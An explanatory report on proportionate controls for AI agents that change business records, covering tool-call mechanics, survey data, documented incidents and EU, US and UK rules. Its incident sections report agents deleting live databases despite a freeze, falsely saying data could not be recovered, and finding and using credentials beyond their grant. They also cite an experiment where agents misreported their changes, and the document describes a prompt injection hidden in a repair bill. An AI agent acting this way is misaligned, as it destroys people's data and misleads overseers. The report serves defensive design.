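# Proportionate governance controls for AI agents that change business records and trigger transactions

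## What changes when an AI agent can write to business systems?

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools to reach a goal. The tools connect the model to other programs, such as a search engine, a customer database or a payment system. Many business agents only look things up and draft text for an employee. Others have write access, which is permission to create, change or delete data in a system. These agents can alter production records, which are entries in live systems that the business and its customers rely on, such as a claim, an account or the batch record of a medicine.

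Regulated companies have long controlled staff who hold such permissions. Much of what they have learned applies to agents, but some of it depends on facts about people that don't apply to software. A check that suits a large payment would be far too expensive for a note on a file, so designers aim for proportionate controls, whose strength and cost match the likelihood and severity of the harm they guard against.

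### From a request to a payment

A simple agent starts from a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes the parts that surround the model. Instructions in ordinary language set out the agent's role and limits. Memory holds information from earlier steps or conversations. Tools let the agent act on other systems.

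The model only produces text, but a fictional motor insurer shows how that text can lead to a payment. The insurer's claims agent makes 1,000 payments a day. It has a separate tool for each of seven actions: reading a claim file, adding a note, changing a claim's status, correcting an address, changing a payee's bank details, issuing a payment and closing a claim. A policyholder uploads a repair bill for £640 and types a request to pay the garage.

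1. The insurer's application, an ordinary program, sends the model a bundle of text. It contains the standing instructions, the policyholder's message and a definition of each tool, with its name, its purpose and the inputs it needs.
2. The model returns a structured request instead of prose. The request names the tool for reading a claim file and gives the claim number. So far nothing has happened in the claims system.
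3. The application runs the request. It logs in to the claims system with its own credentials, fetches the file and sends the contents back to the model along with everything that came before.
4. The file shows an approved repair and names the garage as payee. The model now returns a second request, to issue a payment of £640 on that claim.
5. The application passes this to the payment system, which writes a new row in its table of payments and instructs the bank to transfer the money. A reference number comes back.
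6. With the reference number in its input, the model requests a change of status. The application sends an update to the claims database, and the row for that claim now reads "paid" where it used to read "approved".
7. The model writes a sentence telling the policyholder that the money is on its way.

The policyholder sees only the last step. The developers of the leading models document the same cycle for programmers. OpenAI's *Function calling* breaks it into five steps, with the code running "on the application side", and Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model "never runs anything on its own".

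The important point for control design is the gap between steps 4 and 5, when the model has requested a payment but none has been made. Ordinary software can then check the amount, compare it with the file, and refuse the payment or hold it for a person to review. A component outside the model that does this for every requested action is called a tool gateway, but developers don't have to include one. Anthropic also supplies a "tool runner" that executes tools automatically when the model calls them. This saves programming work, but each request goes straight through unless the developer builds a check into the tool itself. Anthropic notes that some tools run on the model provider's servers. For those tools, the company using the agent has no code of its own between the request and its execution.

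### Action space and autonomy

How much an agent with write access can do depends on its action space and its autonomy, which people often confuse. Its action space is the set of actions it can take, as fixed by its tools and its permissions on them. Its autonomy is how far it decides for itself what to do and when, without a human's approval. Both definitions follow IMDA, which illustrates them with different versions of a software engineering agent.

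One version of the agent can search and read any file to diagnose a fault, and it chooses its own line of inquiry. This gives it a lot of autonomy, but its action space is small because it has no write access and cannot reach outside systems. The worst it can do to the code is misdiagnose it. Another version has a large action space because it can browse the web and modify files, but it has little autonomy because it must either get a human's approval at each step or follow a fixed procedure.

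A business can shrink an agent's action space by removing a tool, though it may lose a function it wanted, or reduce the agent's autonomy by requiring approval, which takes somebody's time. IMDA describes four degrees of human involvement: a person approves every action; approves only significant ones, such as any write to a database; approves only critical steps, such as payments above a set amount; or only observes, perhaps auditing afterwards. The insurer's agent could run at any of the four with the same seven tools.

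For some agents, the possible actions are hard to list. A computer use agent works through a screen, a mouse and a keyboard, so it can do whatever a person could do at that computer. The insurer's list of seven actions is short enough to examine one by one, which is an advantage of building an agent from narrow tools.

The best available picture of where regulated firms stand on both measures is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth survey of its kind by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises the conduct of UK financial firms. The regulators published it on 26 October 2026. They had answers from 196 firms, among them banks, insurers and investment firms, and 105 of these completed the full survey, which held the detailed questions on agents. DIGIT's *How autonomous are AI agents in UK finance?* (2026) gives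 the main figures for those 105:

| What firms reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Have deployed AI agents | 80% |
| Plan to deploy them within 12 months | a further 14% |
| Use agents to support human decisions | 80% |
| Use agents that execute actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Use agents that need human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Use agents with broad autonomy | 2% |
| Use or plan to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes | no more than 9% for any of these |

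The middle rows overlap because a firm can run several kinds of agent. Two per cent of 105 is about two firms. But nearly half the respondents already let an agent carry out some actions within rules, so action space seems to have grown well ahead of autonomy. The insurer's agent, which issues payments, would belong to a small minority. Large trading houses set a similar limit. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

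These numbers need some care because firms reported them to their own supervisors, which gave them a reason to present their agents as well contained. Participation was also voluntary. Berchem (2026) wrote in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, shortly before the survey closed, that all firms were welcome to complete it, and firms with something to report may have been more likely to do so. According to Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025), the research company Gartner had expected 40% of financial firms to be using agents by the end of 2026. The 80% figure may mean that adoption exceeded the forecast, or that firms enthusiastic about AI were more likely to respond.

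Other surveys give different figures, mostly, it seems, because they count different things. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy, as CIO Dive reported. The 93% may be so far above the 2% because "autonomy" could cover the rule-bound agents that 46% of the UK firms run. Definitions of "deployed" evidently vary too, since a global survey that Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* discusses put only about 21% of firms past the pilot stage.

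It is much easier to adopt an AI policy than to operate a control. DIGIT reports that 94% of firms in the full UK survey had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and about the same share reported periodic reviews of their systems.

### Wrong answers and wrong actions

If a chatbot tells a policyholder the wrong excess (the first part of a loss, which the policyholder must pay), the error has no effect until someone acts on it. People do act on wrong answers, sometimes with serious consequences, but they at least have a chance to catch the mistake first. In the payment sequence above, nobody has that chance before the money leaves at step 5. The first person to learn of the payment is the policyholder, at step 7, or the garage.

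A wrong action also spreads, because other systems treat a production record as true. IMDA gives the example of a supply chain agent that invents an inventory figure, causing later steps to order too much or too little stock. The insurer's claims system has similar connections, and even the simplest of the seven tools affects more than its name suggests.

| Action | What it changes | What follows elsewhere |
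|---|---|---|
| Read a claim file | Nothing | Personal data enters the model's input |
| Add a note | Text on the file | Later handlers, and the agent itself, rely on it |
| Change a claim's status | One field | The system sends letters and starts or stops deadlines |
| Correct an address | The policyholder's record | All later post goes to the new address |
| Change a payee's bank details | The payee's record | Every later payment to that payee goes to the new account |
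| Issue a payment | A new payment row and a ledger entry | The bank moves the money |
| Close a claim | The status and any open tasks | Reminders stop, and the insurer releases the money it had set aside |

Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, told Reuters that agents introduce new risks primarily because of "the ability for something to be done at pace". Suppose the insurer issues a new policy wording, and the agent misreads it and fails to deduct a £250 excess from one payment in five. It would then make 200 overpayments a day, totalling £50,000. If an accountant notices at the end of a month with 22 working days, the loss will have reached £1.1 million across 4,400 payments, none of which looked odd by itself. A human handler with the same misunderstanding would have processed only a few dozen claims a day, and a colleague might have read the wording correctly.

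Ordinary software has always been able to repeat an error at machine speed, and companies have lost money that way. But a conventional payment program follows rules that its programmers wrote and could test in advance, while an agent's next action depends on the text it reads, including text that outsiders wrote. For example, a repair bill might contain a line telling the reader to update the garage's bank details. If the agent wrongly treats that line as an instruction, the attack, known as a prompt injection, has succeeded, and the agent makes exactly the error the bill's author intended. Agents therefore combine the speed of software with something closer to the unpredictability of staff, and some companies have already lost live data because of them.

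### Controls built for people

Companies have long dealt with fallible and occasionally dishonest people, and four of their methods matter here. Delegated spending authority sets how much each person may commit. For example, a buyer might have a limit of £5,000 and a department head £50,000, with anything higher going to the board. Segregation of duties splits a sensitive process so that no one can complete it alone. In a typical accounts department, the clerk who enters a supplier's bank details cannot release payments, so a fraud takes two people. Maker-checker applies the same idea to a single action, which one party prepares and another must approve before it takes effect. Change approval protects the systems themselves. A programmer who wants to alter live software files a request, shows test results and waits for approval.

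All four controls rely on unstated assumptions about employees, who work slowly, usually hold one role under one login, may hesitate over something strange, and can lose their jobs over it. None of these assumptions holds for an agent. Two of the insurer's seven tools change a payee's bank details and issue a payment, tasks that an accounts department assigns to different people. A developer who gives the agent one login and all seven tools removes that segregation of duties, quite possibly without noticing. Change approval can also be bypassed, because rewording one sentence of the agent's instructions can alter how it handles all 1,000 payments a day without any change to the payment software.

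The controls for agents fall into four families, each with ancestors among the older methods.

- Thresholds are preset values, counts or levels of doubt at which the agent must stop or ask. They descend from spending authority.
- Escalation sends an action along an escalation route, a defined path from the agent to a named person with authority to decide. Where that person must approve what the agent has prepared, the arrangement is maker-checker with a machine as the maker.
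- An audit trail is a protected record from which a third party can reconstruct who did what, on what authority and why.
- Access limits restrict the systems, records and operations that the agent can reach. Their guiding rule is least privilege: an actor gets only the access its present task needs. Segregation of duties belongs here too.

Treating these as a design constraint means settling them before anyone builds the agent, so that they determine which tools it has and what each tool permits. For example, the payment tool could accept any account number and amount that the model supplies, or it could accept only a claim number and have the application look up the payee's account and the approved sum. With the second design, the model cannot direct money to an account number it found in an email, whatever text it generates. The tool for bank details could go to a separate agent with a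 separate login, or it could only file a request for an employee to act on.

Controls tend to be weaker when they are added to a finished agent. The easiest addition is an instruction to ask before making large payments, which works only if the model follows it. Withholding the permission to make those payments works whatever the model does. Logging added later also can't recover the reasons for last month's payments. IMDA has moved toward treating controls as part of the agent. Version 1.5 of its framework, published in May 2026, added controls, logging and monitoring to the list of an agent's core components, alongside the model and its tools.

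Every restriction also returns some work to staff. If the insurer's agent can only request a change of bank details, an employee has to process those requests, and a policyholder who has just switched banks waits longer for the money.

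## What has gone wrong when agents had write access?

Most of the public record concerns coding agents, which write software and run commands on the computers that host it. Four incidents between July 2025 and April 2026 are documented well enough to reconstruct what happened. Each began with an ordinary task and involved no attacker.

### Replit and the code freeze

Replit is an online service where customers build software by describing what they want to an agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the business software trade, used it to build a web app around a database of executive contacts. The Spanish blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* quotes a Fast Company article describing the arrangement. Lemkin had been working with the agent for nine days. The app, the database and the agent were all on Replit, so the agent could change the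 app's data while still building the app.

Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, but the agent deleted the live database, wiping records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). The freeze seems to have been only an instruction, since the agent still had permission to run database commands.

The agent then told Lemkin, wrongly, that he could not get the data back. As The Stack pointed out, Replit's documentation already described a rollback to an earlier checkpoint that also reverses "any database changes", and this rollback restored the data. Replit's chief executive apologised, according to Tom's Hardware. Lemkin asked how anyone could use the tool in production if it "ignores all orders and deletes your database". The false statement about recovery could have done more lasting harm than the deletion if it had led Lemkin to start again from nothing.

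### Amazon and the Kiro dispute

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, a coding agent made by Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had caused a 13-hour interruption in December 2025. The newspaper relied on four unnamed people, one of whom called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable", according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. The four said that engineers gave Kiro a fault to resolve and let it work without intervening. They said the agent chose to "delete and re-create the environment", in the report's words, quoted in CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*.

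In a copy of the newspaper's text, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, employees said that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which is normally required.

Amazon rejects much of this. It blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and says the same problem could occur with any developer tool or with manual action. It says the incident affected one service, a tool for viewing cloud costs, in one of 39 geographic regions, and led to no customer inquiries. Amazon had also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The newspaper also reported a second incident. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS entirely false, but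 according to the newspaper, the company said only that it did not affect a "customer facing AWS service".

In both accounts of the December event, the permissions were too broad, but the accounts differ over whether the agent's choice was also a cause. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the same environment. But an experienced engineer might well have hesitated before deleting a live system to fix a fault, and a second reviewer would probably have asked why. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, which suggests it saw a gap in approval as well as in permissions. It has not published its internal report, so outsiders can't settle the question.

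A similar dispute followed in March 2026, after outages on Amazon's shopping website. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that internal documents at first cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but that this reference disappeared before the meeting to discuss the incidents. Amazon said publicly that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it.

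### DataTalks.Club and the wrong state file

The fullest account of any incident comes from Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who runs the course platform of DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, which he wrote as alexeyondata, describes the evening of 26 February 2026, when he was moving a different website to AWS with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

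The agent used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud systems according to a written plan. Terraform keeps a state file that lists everything it manages.

1. Grigorev put the new site into the same Terraform setup as the course platform, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude advised him to keep the two apart.
2. He had recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Terraform therefore had no record of the existing systems and began to create them all again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new items and stopped it.
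3. He asked the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those. While it worked, he copied the old Terraform folder across, including the state file.
4. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. Grigorev did not notice.
5. The agent announced that it would use Terraform's destroy command, since this would be cleaner than deleting items another way. Grigorev found that logical and let it run. The command destroyed the platform's database, network and servers.

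The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries, with 1,943,200 rows in one table. The deletion also removed the automatic backups. Grigorev paid for a higher level of support, which added about 10% to his cloud bill, and AWS staff found a copy that he could not see from his account. They restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

Grigorev blames himself, not the agent. He writes that he "over-relied on the AI agent" and had never fully tested his backups. His agents no longer run Terraform commands, he reviews every plan by hand, and he has turned on deletion protection. Anthropic had not responded to Fortune's request for comment when Nolan's article appeared.

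A person was at the keyboard throughout and could have stopped the last command. But the agent gave a plausible explanation and didn't mention that the state file had changed. To notice the problem, he would have had to read the list of what the command was about to delete.

### PocketOS and the domain token

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, its founder, Crane, describes how a coding agent deleted the company's live database on 24 April 2026. The agent was Cursor, a popular coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing, when a credential failed to match.

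The agent decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for an API token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web addresses, but it also worked for every other operation in the company's account at Railway, its hosting provider. The agent then deleted the volume with the live data in a single request, which took nine seconds by Crane's account.

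Railway kept the volume's ordinary backups inside the same volume, so Crane lost access to those too. The newest copy he could restore was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived at rental firms that could not find their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway recovered the data on Sunday from separate disaster backups. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Crane first appealed publicly to Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes of the deletion, and that the recovery took 30 minutes once the two were in touch.

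Crane blames both suppliers. Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive actions, and his project's own rules forbade such actions. Railway's API required no confirmation, and he writes that its tokens were all "effectively root", with unlimited permissions. Cooper told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" had used a token with full permissions on an old route into the system. ABC asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment but published no reply from either.

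Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by Abdelwahab, contradicts Crane on one point, since narrower tokens did exist. But Railway admits that the process for creating a token "didn't make it obvious which one to pick". Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, while the route the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since given both routes the same delay.

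Some social media users said PocketOS had allowed the agent too much access. ACS reported that Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it". That fairly describes what he intended, but any credential an agent can read and use adds to what it can do, whether or not anyone meant to provide it.

An experiment suggests that the behaviour was not a one-off. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, ran small AI models as agents on test databases and left an administrator's credential in one of the tables. Agents with restricted permissions used it in only 24 of 4,032 trials, but most never came across it. Qwen3.5-9B used the credential in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw it, and Gemma-4-12B in 4 of 34. The agents mostly went looking after the database had refused a request. Larger models may behave differently, though Claude Opus 4.6 was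 Anthropic's flagship model when it deleted PocketOS's data.

Crane also published what he calls the agent's confession, in which it lists the rules it broke. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a language model asked to explain itself generates a plausible account from the conversation so far, which by then includes the user's complaint. Replit's agent was wrong about the rollback. In the experiment by Kaya and colleagues, agents left no usable account in at least 20% of the trials where they did damage, mostly because they ran out of turns before reporting. At least 4% of the reports they did write missed or denied the change. The request that reached Railway's servers is better evidence of what happened at PocketOS.

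### Other cases, including a near miss

More recent incidents follow the same pattern but are less well documented. In July 2026 an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data, according to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026), which draws a lesson about unrestricted permissions. In October an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of an entire season of a Swedish reality show (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* adds that the agent had access to the production server.

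One user of Railway's built-in agent seems to have narrowly avoided losing a live database. In a mid-2026 forum post, *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*, danniel-porto reported that the agent had replaced the storage behind the database, which had no backup. Railway's automated reply pointed to the word "Discarded" in the user's screenshots. The agent had only proposed the deletion, which would have taken effect once the user deployed it.

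Kaya and colleagues observe that in the Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS cases, instructions did not stop the agent, and the data survived in a layer that it could not reach. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 207 incidents and exploits in which agents mishandled files. Where the reports made clear whether the owner could recover the files, 23% ended in total loss and 17% in partial loss.

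The same study found that agents overwrote files in 44% of cases and deleted them in 39%. Some replaced real content with generated data. This damage matters more to an insurer than news coverage suggests, because people notice a missing database within minutes, while a wrong figure in a claim can go unnoticed for months.

### Money and regulated firms

None of these incidents happened inside a bank, insurer or drug maker, and none was a case of an agent paying the wrong person. The closest reports concern bank customers' own agents. In October 2026, Axios reported that AI agents had reached accounts at major US banks. Customers had generally supplied the login details, but some agents appeared to exceed their instructions, according to EconoTimes' *Axios Reports AI Agents Reached U.S. Bank Accounts, Sometimes Beyond Instructions* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI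 agent activity* reported that some also attempted transactions that breached policy. The banks had not deployed these agents and could not set their permissions, so the reports are weak evidence of how a regulated firm's own agent would fail.

The lack of a well-documented case has several possible explanations. Few such agents may exist, since no more than 9% of firms in the UK survey used or planned to use agents to initiate payments. The controls on those agents may work. Failures may also stay private, because a firm can correct a wrong payment and compensate the customer without telling the public. A loss on the scale of Knight Capital's in 2012, when faulty trading software nearly ruined the broker within an hour, would be hard to hide. The lack of a documented case is therefore some evidence against disasters of that size, but almost none against a steady run of small errors.

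Collecting more incidents doesn't solve the problem. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, gathered 487 public records of agent failures, attacks and demonstrated weaknesses. They warn that the collection cannot be used to calculate failure rates, partly because people seldom report controls that work. Information on financial losses was too sparse to analyse. Among records in which an AI agent acted, real harm occurred in 54% of those with fully autonomous agents and 8% of those with agents that needed human approval. This difference is weak evidence for human approval because the second group has 25 records, and 23 of them describe security researchers' findings or demonstrations, which rarely harm anyone.

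Payments would also make recovery harder. After PocketOS restored its three-month-old backup, its newest customers were missing from the database, but Stripe, the payment company, kept billing them. Suppose the motor insurer loses its claims database at 3 p.m., when the agent has made 600 of the day's 1,000 payments, and restores a copy from midnight. The bank has already moved the money for those 600 claims, but the restored database marks them "approved" again. Unless someone first compares the claims with the bank's records, the agent could pay all 600 a second time.

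### Which control was missing

Matching an incident to a missing control involves judgement. *The CASE Framework* (2026) sorted 62 agent incidents by the layer of control that failed. Separate codings of the secondary causes had an average overlap of only 0.17, where 1 would mean identical lists. The table therefore separates what the people involved said from inference.

| Incident | Control missing or failed | Stated by those involved or reporters | Inference |
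|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Access limit: the agent could still change live data during the freeze | Lemkin had declared a freeze, and the agent broke it | Withdrawing write access would have prevented the deletion |
| Kiro, December 2025 | Least privilege; maker-checker | Amazon says the permissions were too broad; employees say nobody had to give a second approval | A reviewer would have refused the deletion |
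| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Human review of the plan; protection against deletion; backups beyond the agent's reach | Grigorev names all three | Separate setups for the two sites would have spared the course platform |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Least privilege on the token; a delay before deletion | Railway concedes both; Crane also blames the lack of a confirmation step | Keeping the token off the agent's computer would have been enough |
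| Live database mistaken for a test one, July 2026 | Least privilege | Antipov points to unrestricted permissions | The agent could reach both databases from the same session |
| Swedish TV season, October 2026 | Access limit; supervision | News reports mention server access and an unsupervised agent | Both attributions, since no detailed account by the production company or toolmaker supports them |

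Access limits appear in some form in every row, but this may partly reflect how investigators work. After a deletion, anyone can confirm that the agent had permission to delete, but finding out why the model chose to is much harder.

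## What do regulators require, and what do they mean by proportionate?

Regulators rarely specify which controls a company should put on an AI agent. They ask for controls proportionate to the risk, leave the company to work out what that means, and judge the result later, sometimes after customers have lost money. The motor insurer could not find out from any of their main documents on AI whether a £640 repair payment needs a second approval.

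### What "proportionate" depends on

The European Union's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, applies proportionality to human oversight of what it calls high-risk systems. Oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", according to the European Commission's *Article 14*. All three factors describe the system and its use, and none refers to the size of the company running it.

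American bank regulators take a bank's size into account. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), issued with two other agencies in April 2026, sets out an approach tailored to a bank's risk from its models and "the size and complexity of its operations". The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets, though a smaller bank that relies heavily on complex models may also need it.

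The FCA takes a middle course. In July 2026 it reviewed how firms check that customers get good outcomes, whether or not AI is involved. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA good and poor practice examples in relation to monitoring consumer outcomes* (2026) reports that smaller firms may track a short list of indicators if they can show how they find and deal with harm to customers. This seems the most sensible way to take a firm's size into account. A small insurer can reasonably have fewer committees and shorter reports, but it has as much reason as a large one to check an agent's changes to bank details, because a policyholder whose payment goes to the wrong account loses the same amount either way.

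All three approaches leave the firm to estimate the harm, choose the controls and explain the choice. SR 26-2 gives the most help with the estimate. A bank judges how material a model is by its exposure, meaning how much of the bank's business depends on the output, and its purpose, since a model that manages the bank's financial risks matters more than one that doesn't. The bank may only need to list and monitor an immaterial model, while a material one needs thorough testing and oversight.

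A firm that grades its own risks has an incentive to grade them low, because low grades mean cheaper controls. To counter this, the American agencies call for "effective challenge", a critical review by experts who are independent of the model's developers and have enough standing to force a change. This works only if the reviewers understand the technology, and such reviewers are likely to be hard to find in a firm that has just deployed its first agent.

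### Three articles of the EU AI Act

The Act divides most duties between the provider, which develops an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it. A bank that builds a lending agent for its own use and puts it into service under its own name can be both, even if another company supplies the underlying language model.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to log events automatically throughout its life. The logs are meant to help spot situations in which the system could become dangerous or has changed substantially, help the provider follow the system after sale, and help the deployer monitor it, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12*, a law firm's copy of the text.

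Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. It can build the oversight measures in, specify measures for the deployer to put in place, or do both. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias, which is people's tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking
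- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

Some of these duties are better suited to systems that advise people than to systems that act. The clause on automation bias specifically mentions systems that provide information or recommendations for a decision. A person can easily override a recommendation, but an agent may already have sent a letter or a payment, which the deployer can reverse only if it has prepared a way to do so.

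Article 14 also requires stronger oversight when a system is more autonomous. Suppose two lenders use the same model to assess loan applications. One lender's agent drafts a decision for a loan officer to sign, while the other's sends refusals to applicants by itself. The applicants have as much at stake in both cases, but the second lender must provide stronger oversight because no one checks the agent's decisions before they reach the customer. Article 14 doesn't say how much stronger, or whether a person must approve each refusal. It sets a number of reviewers only for certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, where at least two people must confirm a match, with some exceptions for police and border work.

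Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, these include following the provider's instructions, assigning competent people to oversight, monitoring the system, keeping its logs for at least six months, reporting risks and incidents, and informing people when the system helps make decisions about them. Financial firms avoid some duplication. A bank that complies with existing rules on its internal governance also meets the Act's monitoring duty, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*. The text quoted in Cyberday's *Minimum log retention periods in deployed high-risk AI systems* requires the bank to keep the logs with the documents it already keeps under financial law.

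A company also has to prove that its oversight exists. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, warns that companies tend to offer an organisational chart as proof. Better evidence would name the reviewer and state which decisions that person may take, what triggers a review and the escalation route. It would also include a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

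### Which business agents are high-risk?

These duties apply only to high-risk systems. Some are parts of products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. The others are stand-alone systems with uses listed in Annex III of the Act. The table applies that list to some common business agents.

| What the agent does | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks job applicants | Yes | Annex III covers recruitment |
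| Decides whether a person qualifies for a loan | Yes | Annex III covers assessments of people's creditworthiness |
| Looks for fraud in loan applications | No | The entry on credit makes an exception for detecting financial fraud |
| Sets the price of a person's health insurance | Yes | Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance |
| Pays motor insurance claims | No | The insurance entry covers neither motor policies nor claims |
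| Pays suppliers or reorders stock | No | No entry covers these tasks |

A system on the list can escape the category if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, unless it profiles individuals.

If the motor insurer sold policies in Ireland, its claims agent would therefore fall outside Articles 12, 14 and 26. But many drivers pay monthly, which is often a form of credit. If the insurer also had the agent decide who qualifies for monthly payments, that use would be high-risk. A small addition to an agent's work can change its legal category, so somebody has to recheck it whenever the agent gains a tool or a task.

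An agent making 1,000 payments a day is not high-risk, because Article 14 guards against risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which do not include a company's own financial losses. Other laws, including those on data protection and insurance, still protect the policyholders. In August 2025 the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority published its *Opinion on AI governance and risk management*, which explains how existing insurance law applies to AI systems outside the high-risk category. It also calls for governance in proportion to the risk, so the same principle would apply to the insurer, but in less detail.

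None of the three articles applies to any company yet. They were due to take effect for stand-alone systems on 2 August 2026, but an EU amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, the National Law Review reports. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to write the technical standards that will explain how to comply, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). Other duties were not postponed. Companies must already take steps to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it, and national authorities gained their enforcement powers in August 2026.

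### The United States: guidance that leaves agents out

From 2011, American banks managed the risk of errors in their models under guidance known as SR 11-7. SR 26-2 replaced most of it, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). A "model" here is a complex quantitative method that turns data into estimates, such as the probability that a borrower will default.

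In a footnote to SR 26-2, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". The main text also excludes software that follows fixed rules with no statistical or economic theory behind it. Suppose a bank's payment agent gets a fraud score from a conventional statistical model before each transfer. SR 26-2 gives the bank detailed guidance on the fraud model. It doesn't cover a tool gateway that simply enforces fixed limits, or the language model that decides what to do with the score, so the bank has almost no guidance on the agent itself.

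There is a reasonable case for excluding agents. Much of the guidance concerns estimates that a bank can compare with actual outcomes, and an agent's sequence of actions is harder to test that way. If the agencies had applied the guidance to agents anyway, banks might have filled in forms that missed the real risks. But American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that the exclusion leaves bankers to sort out agentic AI for themselves.

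Agents are still regulated despite the exclusion. The same footnote tells banks to let their existing risk management and governance practices guide the controls on any tool the document doesn't cover. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reads this to mean that agents fall under the expectations that apply to banks in general. SR 26-2 is not binding even for the models it covers, so the legal force comes from elsewhere. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* explains that supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but will do so when poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The footnote would therefore be a weak defence for a bank whose agent repeatedly paid the wrong people.

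Narrower American rules apply whatever technology a company uses. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers with market access to check orders before they reach the market. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers controls over financial reporting, and HIPAA protects health data. Drug makers must follow 21 CFR Part 11 on electronic records, and lenders must give reasons when they refuse credit.

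In April 2026, the bank regulators announced plans to ask the industry for information on generative and agentic AI, which could lead to guidance. In July, CRA still described the request as planned.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees American brokers, gives more specific guidance on agents in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, published in December 2025. FINRA warns that agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority the user meant to give them, or take so many steps that the result is hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems and data, where to involve a person, how to track the agent's actions and decisions, and how to restrict what it does. These suggestions correspond closely to access limits, escalation, audit trails and thresholds. But the report creates no new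 legal duties and gives no figures for any of these four controls.

### The United Kingdom: a named manager answers for the agent

The FCA set out its expectations on 24 November 2026 in *Our approach to Agentic AI*. Its main point, which is not new, is that a regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for following the rules, whether the firm built the AI system or bought it (Albu, 2026, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*).

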